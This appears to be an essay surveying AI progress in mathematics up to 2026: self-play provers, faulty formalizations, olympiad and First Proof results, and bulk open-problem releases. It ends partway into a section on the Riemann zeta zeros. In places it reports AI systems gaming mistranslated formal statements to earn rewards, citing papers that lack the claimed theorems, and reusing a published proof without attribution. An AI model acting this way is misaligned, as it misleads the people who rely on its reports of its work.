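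Inventing problems is a more ambitious approach, because it could in principle supply new ones indefinitely. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the system invents problems by following links at random.

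That result is less impressive than it sounds, because joining theorems with "and" also makes their number grow extremely fast. Chen and Li note that in practice inventors tend to produce artificially complex theorems that are not fundamental. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's inventor concentrated on particular topics even when it started from varied statements. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to counter this. It should help a prover practise more widely, but varied theorems can still be dull. Lean can't identify the interesting ones, because it gives the same verdict on trivial and important theorems.

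### When the formal problem is wrong

If a problem is mistranslated, a model can be rewarded for a proof that has nothing to do with the original. For example, in the exercise "If x + 5 = 2, show that x² = 9," no x satisfies the condition if the translator makes x a natural number. Any conclusion then follows, even x² = 10, so the model can earn full marks without working out x².

Other mistakes make a true statement false. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge. Suppose an exercise is to prove that the sum of infinitely many positive numbers is larger than the first of them, and the translator forgets to require that the sum converges. If every number is 1, the sum in Lean is 0, which is less than 1, so the translated statement is false. A model that looks only for proofs would waste all its attempts on it.

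Mistakes in meaning are common because compiling a statement does not detect them. In *AIProver* (2026), Claude Opus 5 translated 771 pieces of research mathematics. 89.4% of the translations compiled, but only 23.1% also passed a check on their meaning. *AIProver*'s own system did better, at 94.8% and 39.0%. School problems are probably easier to translate, but even carefully maintained collections contain errors. The formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier, lacked a hypothesis, so Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of it. ByteDance's prover "solved" some open problems of Paul Erdős whose formal versions were trivial or simplified, and the researchers left these out of their list.

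How much a translation error matters depends on what the translation is for. A model can still learn valid reasoning from a statement that differs from the original, as long as the statement is not trivial, and disproving a false one is also good practice. AlphaProof's enormous set of translations could therefore be useful despite many errors. But if the model spends much of its time on contradictory assumptions, it will learn to look for loopholes. And someone who wants the answer to the original question gains nothing from a proof of a different statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the statement is faithful, a checked proof need not contribute anything new.

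### What this implies about self-improvement

These experiments show that a model can improve by practising on its own verified proofs, without people marking each attempt. It is much less clear how far this can go. Some published curves flatten, but for different reasons. DeepSeek's large model solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, which was much harder for it, the model solved 22 problems with 32 attempts each and 49 with 1,024. This suggests that the MiniF2F curve probably flattened partly because few solvable problems were left.

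ByteDance's researchers found that the number of PutnamBench problems their full system solved rose with the logarithm of the computing it used. Each doubling of computing therefore added about the same number of solved problems, so each further problem took more computing than the last. This result measures the gains from searching with an already trained model, and the gains from further training could be larger or smaller.

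It is hard to compare how much different experiments gained from their computing because developers often do not publish how much they used. Kripner and Straka had to estimate the computing behind DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and they note that the published figures for several other provers leave out the computing used to train the general model they started from. Scores for a single attempt are not comparable either. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect can include 16 revisions of its plan, while one by AxProverBase can include 50 rounds of work.

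Training can also take much less computing. NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each, using roughly a ninetieth of the computing used by HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system from Meta that had solved 41.0%. But NanoProof practised on about 97,000 problems that others had already translated, and its total excludes the computing needed to translate them. By Kripner and Straka's count, translation accounted for about a third of AlphaProof's computing.

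People also made many of the improvements. Between Seed-Prover 1.0 and 1.5, ByteDance's researchers changed the tools, the training problems and the search method. In a stronger test of self-improvement, researchers would make no such changes, let the system invent its own problems, and train it with several amounts of computing. They would then test each version on unseen problems chosen by people. If the results kept improving with more computing, that would be good evidence that a model can keep teaching itself useful mathematics.

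## Controlled tests, from olympiad problems to unpublished research questions

### The olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems every July, so no model can have been trained on them beforehand. Contestants must be under 20 and have two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

| Year | Best AI score | Systems | Conditions |
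|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 (silver-medal standard) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, from Google DeepMind | Experts translated the problems; some solutions took up to three days |
| 2025 | 35 (gold-medal standard) | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Plain language, within the contestants' time limit |
| 2026 | 42 (full marks) | Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | No human help; solutions due by a deadline |

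In 2024, as Jiang and colleagues explain, AlphaProof worked in Lean while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in a specialised symbolic language. The improvement in 2025 was larger than the seven-point gain suggests, because the models no longer needed translators or days of searching. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports a perfect score by a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company. RedNote received the 2026 problems after the contestants had sat the exam and sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also tried the problems on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math and on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported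 that all four scored the maximum 42 points. His test was informal, but it suggests that the IMO can no longer be used to rank the best systems.

AI systems are making similar progress on the Putnam competition for undergraduates. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 contest within nine hours, writing its proofs in Lean.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote its problems specifically for the benchmark and kept them private. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, but a model can sometimes find the right answer without being able to prove that it is right. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 adds about 50 harder problems. At the launch, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31%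 of Tier 4.

Epoch AI has also assembled unsolved problems. One list included the search for the elliptic curve of rank 30 that Alpöge and Howell found with Claude. A newer set with stricter rules, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), contains 68 of the 652 problems still open on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions, chosen for interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance, for at most $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

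These are very low scores for models that do so well on competition problems. Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. AI systems had already solved some of Erdős's questions by August 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list, so the easiest ones for AI were gone. The format also matters, because a model has to complete the proof in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* therefore measures roughly the limit of what public models could do that summer, and is weak evidence of how well they do on ordinary research questions.

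### How First Proof works

First Proof, a project led by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, tests AI on questions that researchers have answered in their own work but whose answers they have not yet published. Experts can judge an AI's attempt because the answers exist, but no model can have read them.

In February 2026 the organisers posted ten such questions, let anyone work on them for a week, and then released the solutions. They did not grade the attempts or control how much people helped. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos wrote in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they had "AI-solved" two of the questions, subject to an audit.

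For the second batch, the organisers ran everything themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. They could not discuss them with an AI system unless it kept no data. Each also wrote a statement in advance about the proof's novelty and difficulty.
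2. The contributors tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes. The organisers discarded two candidates that followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test.
3. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud account. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input.
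4. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees, who rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. The organisers treated the first two grades as passes.

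### The second batch: seven problems out of ten

One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and have them check or improve one another's work.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
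| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together they passed seven. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. It probably would have passed, since the two other systems built on the same model did. Momus also had technical trouble.

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, which also used extra computing, was the only system to pass Problems 3 and 5, and its solution to Problem 5 was the most impressive of the test. That problem concerns an equation for heat flow along a rod under random disturbances, with an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. Three mathematicians had shown, after four to five weeks of work, that the rod cannot settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. For $313, ProofCouncil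 found a different proof that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

Three systems passed Problem 2 in a different way, by adapting a published proof. Richard Schwartz had worked on and off for about four years before proving that a strip of paper twisted and joined into a Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the bending paper with maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that a model could not simply quote his theorem. All three systems translated his argument into the new setting, and two even reused the labels on his diagrams without citing him in the bibliography. Adapting a known proof is a normal part of research, but a journal would probably have rejected these solutions for plagiarism.

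Abouzaid and colleagues report that the failed solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hard ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one ChatGPT quoted was essentially the statement it had to prove.

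It is natural to assume that the systems solved what people find easy. Six contributors gave usable estimates of the time involved, and these estimates don't fit that assumption well:

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability theory) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | Two weeks at a third of full time | 0 of 4 |
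| 10 (operator algebras) | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random heat equation) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy needed several months over two attempts to solve Problem 6, while ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless solution for $11. The comparison favors the AI, because the times reported for people include false starts and working out what to prove, which the systems did not have to do. Even so, if difficulty for people were the main factor, it is hard to see why every system failed on Problem 4.

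Williams gave another explanation in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), saying that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation, but Problem 6 fits less well, because Greene and McCoy knew of little related work and thought their own argument rather novel. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, said that on some problems the systems missed one unexpected idea, while on others they had the right plan but could not carry out all the details. More computing seems more likely to help with the details than with the missing idea.

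The title of Castelvecchi's article claims more than the test could show. The organisers accepted only problems that people had already solved, and no mathematician tried to solve ten problems from ten fields in a day. Preliminary trials also removed problems that were easy for AI, which tended to lower the score, while the eight-page limit tended to raise it by excluding long arguments. So seven out of ten is not an estimate of the share of research questions that AI could answer in June 2026.

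Checking the solutions took much more human time than running the systems. ChatGPT spent less than six hours on the nine problems for which its time was logged, or about 40 minutes each. Thirty experts met for two days at Harvard to grade all 39 solutions, and the editors then needed a few more days to settle the verdicts.

### The third batch: every problem solved by some system

In October 2026 the organisers repeated the test with five systems and ten new problems, allowing human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. Scores ran from −1 to 1, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results, counting a solution as correct if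 it scored at least 0.5 for correctness:

| System | Main model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

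First Proof (2026) describes ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model as each solving two more problems than before. For ProofCouncil, this presumably counts the problem it lost to server errors in June. With ten problems per batch, such a gain could be luck. A system with a steady 60% chance of solving each problem would often score 5 in one batch and 7 in the next. The drop in the OpenAI model's cost, from $117 in June to $36 in October, is harder to attribute to chance.

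ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. Each extra solution therefore cost more than $900, compared with about $5 for each of GPT-6 Astra's seven. Even $900 is cheap compared with weeks of a mathematician's time. But spending more on a harness does not reliably help, since MerLean did worse than the model it was partly built on.

Writing improved less than correctness. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition, although nearly all of them were correct.

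### What controlled tests fix and what they leave out

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the cost, the human help, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely test different models on the same problems.

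First Proof addresses all of these. The organisers fixed the problems in advance, ran the systems themselves, and published the failures, costs and logs. Keeping the answers off the internet prevents a model from memorising them, but a problem can still resemble a published one, as Schwartz's did. *FrontierMath Erdős* has the same strengths except on contamination, because a solution to an open problem may draw heavily on existing papers, which can make it hard to tell how much of it is new.

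To keep the test fair, First Proof accepted only publicly available models in June. This excluded some of the best systems, including Google's Aletheia, which was designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the companies could do.

The tests omit parts of mathematics itself, and these omissions matter more for judging how fast the subject could move. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, and that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Every First Proof problem came from somebody who had already chosen the question and knew that it had an answer with a fairly short proof. Some problems also included the statement to be proved. A researcher usually has none of this information and may spend months trying to prove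 a false statement. The 24-hour limit also excludes projects in which early results change the later questions.

Formal tests also leave out whole subjects. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, notes that such a test can use only statements that can be expressed with Mathlib's definitions, perhaps with short additions.

### Did olympiad success predict research success?

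Kimi K3 is the clearest evidence that a high olympiad score is not enough to show that a model can solve research problems. By Das's account, it got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems in July. In October, the First Proof system built on it produced solutions at a total cost of about $2,000, and all of them contained major errors. The comparison is imperfect because Das's test was informal and a poor harness could have held the model back. But the referees found the system generally less capable than OpenAI's best model of December 2025, which suggests a large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models that the olympiad results did not reveal.

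Olympiad problems differ from research in ways that could produce such a gap. They have solutions that a school student can find in a few hours, using a limited set of methods. Much of the work on First Proof's problems is finding the relevant literature and using it correctly, and many submissions failed at this.

AlphaProof's record is harder to interpret. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent that could call on AlphaProof, a prover built for olympiad problems, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The agent also used other models, so the total doesn't show how much AlphaProof contributed.

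Olympiad results were a better guide to progress over time. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and less than a year later public models were solving unpublished research problems for about $12 each, most likely because the same general improvements in reasoning raised both scores. If so, olympiad results can help show how fast the leading models are improving, even though they are little help in judging which of two high-scoring models is better at research.

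Forecasters in 2024 had only the earliest olympiad results to draw on. Tao expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. That forecast now looks too slow, since a model solved 31% of an even harder set fourteen months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that AI able to prove unsolved theorems could arrive as early as 2026. He was right about theorems, but the AI he described would also surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which is a much stronger claim. These two prominent forecasts are not a fair sample of what sceptics and optimists believed.

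The statements that First Proof's contributors wrote before the June test are better evidence because they contain predictions about specific problems. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction for Problem 8, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. No system passed, though UCLA's system made real progress. Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to Problem 2 that did not resemble his own, but no system produced one.

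## Open problems attempted in bulk, and how successes were counted

First Proof's organisers knew the answers to their problems and ran every system themselves. Lists of open problems are much longer and closer to ordinary research, but people decide for themselves which problems to give an AI, how long to let it try and which results to announce. A count of solved problems is therefore harder to interpret than a test score.

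### The Erdős problems database

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of questions scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect them. By the beginning of 2026 it listed more than 1,100 problems, and in August, 652 of them were listed as open. On the site, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so someone may already have solved a problem with that label.

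Overlooking this distinction led to an embarrassing mistake in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, was among those who announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, and he later deleted his post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The claim was that the model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out within days that it had found solutions other people had already published, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. A model that can search the literature for forgotten papers can save someone months of work on a solved problem, but finding those papers doesn't show that it can prove something new.

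Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that several problems had moved from open to solved in recent weeks, with AI credited in many cases. Terence Tao's public list then included eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself, and six on which it had helped by finding earlier research. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was far better known than most problems on the site. By August, according to Tao, problem sites such as Bloom's contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thought many were probably correct, but a substantial number had no expert volunteering to vouch for them, and several people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

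Successes like these give little information about how often AI fails. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of Erdős problems that separates solutions found in the literature from other kinds of progress. In that study, Tony Feng and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, ran the mathematics system Aletheia on 700 problems marked open. After an automatic filter, people graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a reading of the question that Erdős could not have intended, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 13 settled the intended question, 8 by finding a solution in the literature and 5 with a proof that seemed new.

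The success rate was 13 in 700 (1.9%) counting solutions already in the literature, and 5 in 700 (0.7%) excluding them. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned that a model may reproduce a published argument without anyone noticing, so some of the five solutions could already have been published.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

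OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 21 September, the company said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each covering one problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

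One of the results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a program could decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page manuscript extends the negative answer to fractions, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the manuscript relies on two other new results from the same release.

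Such dependence means that one mistake can invalidate several papers. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a lower limit on the share of faulty papers because nobody could have read most of them in one day.

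About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. A post by theHigherGeometer quotes Xena's finding that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, which the blog calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

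For the other 250 or so theorems, somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the code contains no tricks. In mid-November, according to Xena, nobody had yet done these checks systematically. They are much quicker than reading the proofs. For example, the formal statement of one major result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error.

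### Why 9% is not a success rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the 372 include partial progress. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved. In another 27%, the model settled special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 5.9%. Neither rate accounts for proofs that may later turn out to be wrong or already known.

The rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company could raise its rate by leaving out hard problems, and lower it by adding the most famous ones, without any change in the model. Other attempts in bulk had lower rates:

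| Attempt | Problems tried | Counted as successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 13, of which 5 seemed new | 1.9% |
| Agent that could call AlphaProof, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9.3% |

The models did improve, but the results in the table are not directly comparable, because the last attempt covered most areas of mathematics, accepted proofs in ordinary language and counted partial results, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to write a complete Lean proof. The table does suggest that well over 90% of attempts at open problems still failed in the autumn of 2026, even with an excellent model.

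The 9% is probably lower than the share of these problems that the model could have solved with more attempts, because OpenAI mostly used one prompt per problem. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, at least one of 20 tries would succeed about 64% of the time. In practice the tries are not independent, because a model that misses an idea once may miss it again, so the real gain may be smaller.

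### How long conjectures used to stay open

Whether several hundred results in six weeks is fast depends on how quickly mathematicians settled open problems before. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, somebody resolved it. It updated their status in 2020. Leaving out the conjectures that were still open would have made the typical wait look too short, so AI Impacts used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that also includes patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that point mathematicians resolved soon afterwards.

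The results fitted a curve on which half of all conjectures are still open about 117 years after they are proposed, and a quarter after about 234. On this curve, an open conjecture has roughly a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any given year, however old it is.

At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 24 of 4,000 open problems a year, so OpenAI's 234 claimed full solutions, which the model produced in under six weeks, would represent about ten years of progress.

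This comparison is too crude to measure acceleration. Wikipedia's conjectures are famous, and AI Impacts warned that its sample was likely to be biased. People usually remember a conjecture proved within a year only as a theorem, so the sample probably leaves out many that were proved quickly, and the half-life for ordinary conjectures is likely to be shorter. OpenAI's list is so long that it must contain many problems much less famous than those on Wikipedia. People may have been solving problems like these at several per cent a year, in which case 234 solutions would represent much less than ten years of work.

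The two figures also describe different things, since the half-life comes from centuries of steady work and the October release from the first time anyone tried a particular model on a large stock of problems. Suppose that 6% of the problems on a list need only a few weeks of an expert's attention, which nobody has given them. A model that can do such work will solve them on its first pass and may solve almost no others on its second. Someone who saw only the first pass might expect 6% every six weeks, which would leave fewer than 60% of the problems open after a year.

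A fairer test would use a fixed list of problems. Researchers could count how many of them people solved each year before 2025, then run each new model on the rest. Bloom's site could support this if it recorded when each problem was added and who had worked on it. However, Bloom still adds problems, and the attention from AI companies has probably encouraged more people to work on the old ones.

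### What mathematicians asked laboratories to disclose

Most of these difficulties would be smaller if companies published more about their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. An unconfirmed rumour relayed by theHigherGeometer put the number of attempts at about 500, a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right and the $2,000 covers only the successes, the figure leaves out the cost of the other 98% of attempts.

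OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, stresses that the members receive no money from OpenAI and have signed nothing that limits what they may say publicly, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements.

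The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before the October release. Its requests for results that no human yet understands can be compared with what OpenAI published:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "Internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
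| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours for the average result |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Statistics on attempts, with about 4,000 problems tried |
| How the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
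| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45% of the papers |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code |

The number of attempts helps in estimating how much time each success took once failures are included. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took three hours. If each unsuccessful attempt took about as long, the model ran for roughly 32 hours for every problem on which it made progress. The true figure could be quite different, because the model might have stopped early on some problems and run much longer on others.

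The prompts also matter because one that says only "prove or disprove this" leaves the model to find the approach, while one that suggests a technique may contain the main idea. Outsiders can see only ten of the 372 prompts and have to take OpenAI's description of the rest on trust. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rechecking a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it and independently reconstructing the argument. The Lean code lets anyone recheck many of the October proofs, but only OpenAI can rerun the process, because the model is not public.

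AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, a more basic objection that disclosure would not resolve. OpenAI replied in its announcement that such tests are important for developing tools that advance mathematics and other sciences, and that it was working towards releasing the model. Mathematicians are also under some pressure to disclose more. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asks them to include a section on tools and computing in their papers.

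### Neglected problems and important ones

The first open problems AI solves are probably ones that nobody had time for. Open questions far outnumber mathematicians, and many Erdős problems had probably received only a few days of serious attention in decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the first AI solutions as difficult to interpret because it was often unclear how hard people had tried to solve the problems. To reduce this uncertainty, Epoch AI built its own list from questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

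Neglect can't explain the whole October release, because specialists had worked for decades on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Leech and colleagues also report that the apparent proofs include 90 of a "top 500" of open problems, or 18%. If OpenAI tried all 500, the rate on the other 3,500 was about 8%. One would expect the reverse if the model had mainly solved neglected questions. But AI models drew up the ranking, which may be biased towards problems that are easy to state or that appear often in the models' training data. The 90 may also include partial results.

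Even a perfect record of attempts would not show how much each solution matters. The October release can be counted as 722 papers, 372 problems or 234 full solutions, and none of these counts measures importance. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI describes sorting its open problems into tiers of significance based on the opinions of mathematicians, especially its editorial board. This is probably the best available method, but experts can misjudge a problem's importance before they see what its solution leads to. Tao adds that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Solving famous problems used to be a fair sign of progress because it usually required new theory, but a company that wants many solutions has no particular reason to choose problems that require it.

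One of the 372 results was a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. It counts as one result in the total, as does a special case of a question that only a few specialists had asked.

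## What the largest AI results of 2026 consumed

A total of 372 results gives little idea of what it takes to solve one important problem. The companies and mathematicians behind five AI results of 2026, each important enough to study individually, have described at least part of the work. Only two of these accounts include the number of tokens the models produced.

### Unit distances in the plane (May)

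In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in the plane, can be exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes 1. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so each point of a whole-number grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking a large grid to make that distance 1 gives about 8n pairs. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give slightly more pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better: for every ε > 0, the largest possible number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+ε). The best upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), and Computational Complexity (2026) notes that there was little further progress on either the upper or the lower bound until May.

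On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but as n grows it eventually exceeds the gain from Erdős's grids.

Those grids work because of the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 can give 4 + 7i or 8 − i, both at distance √65 from zero. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich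 theory. Number theorists had known these tools since the 1960s but had not expected them to matter for this kind of geometry.

OpenAI used a general-purpose model that it had not set up to search through proof strategies. The company gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems and reports no human guidance towards the proof. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI later tested how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing, but it did not disclose the tokens, hours or cost of the original proof.

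### Two thirds of the zeta zeros (August)

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how closely the primes follow their average distribution. Each relevant zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in Gauss's estimate for the number of primes up to x, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like x^β. If every such zero has real part 1/2, as Riemann conjectured, the error stays close to √x in size. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the error would then be less than (√x log x)/(8π), which is about 550 when x is a million (the actual error there is 130). When x is 10²⁰, a single zero with real part 0.9 could contribute an error of very roughly 10¹⁸, while √x is 10¹⁰.

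Until November nobody could prove that all these zeros lie on the "critical line", where the real part is 1/2, so mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share as possible. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them do, Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least one third do, and by 2020 the proven share was 5/12, about 41.7%. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to about 67.2%.

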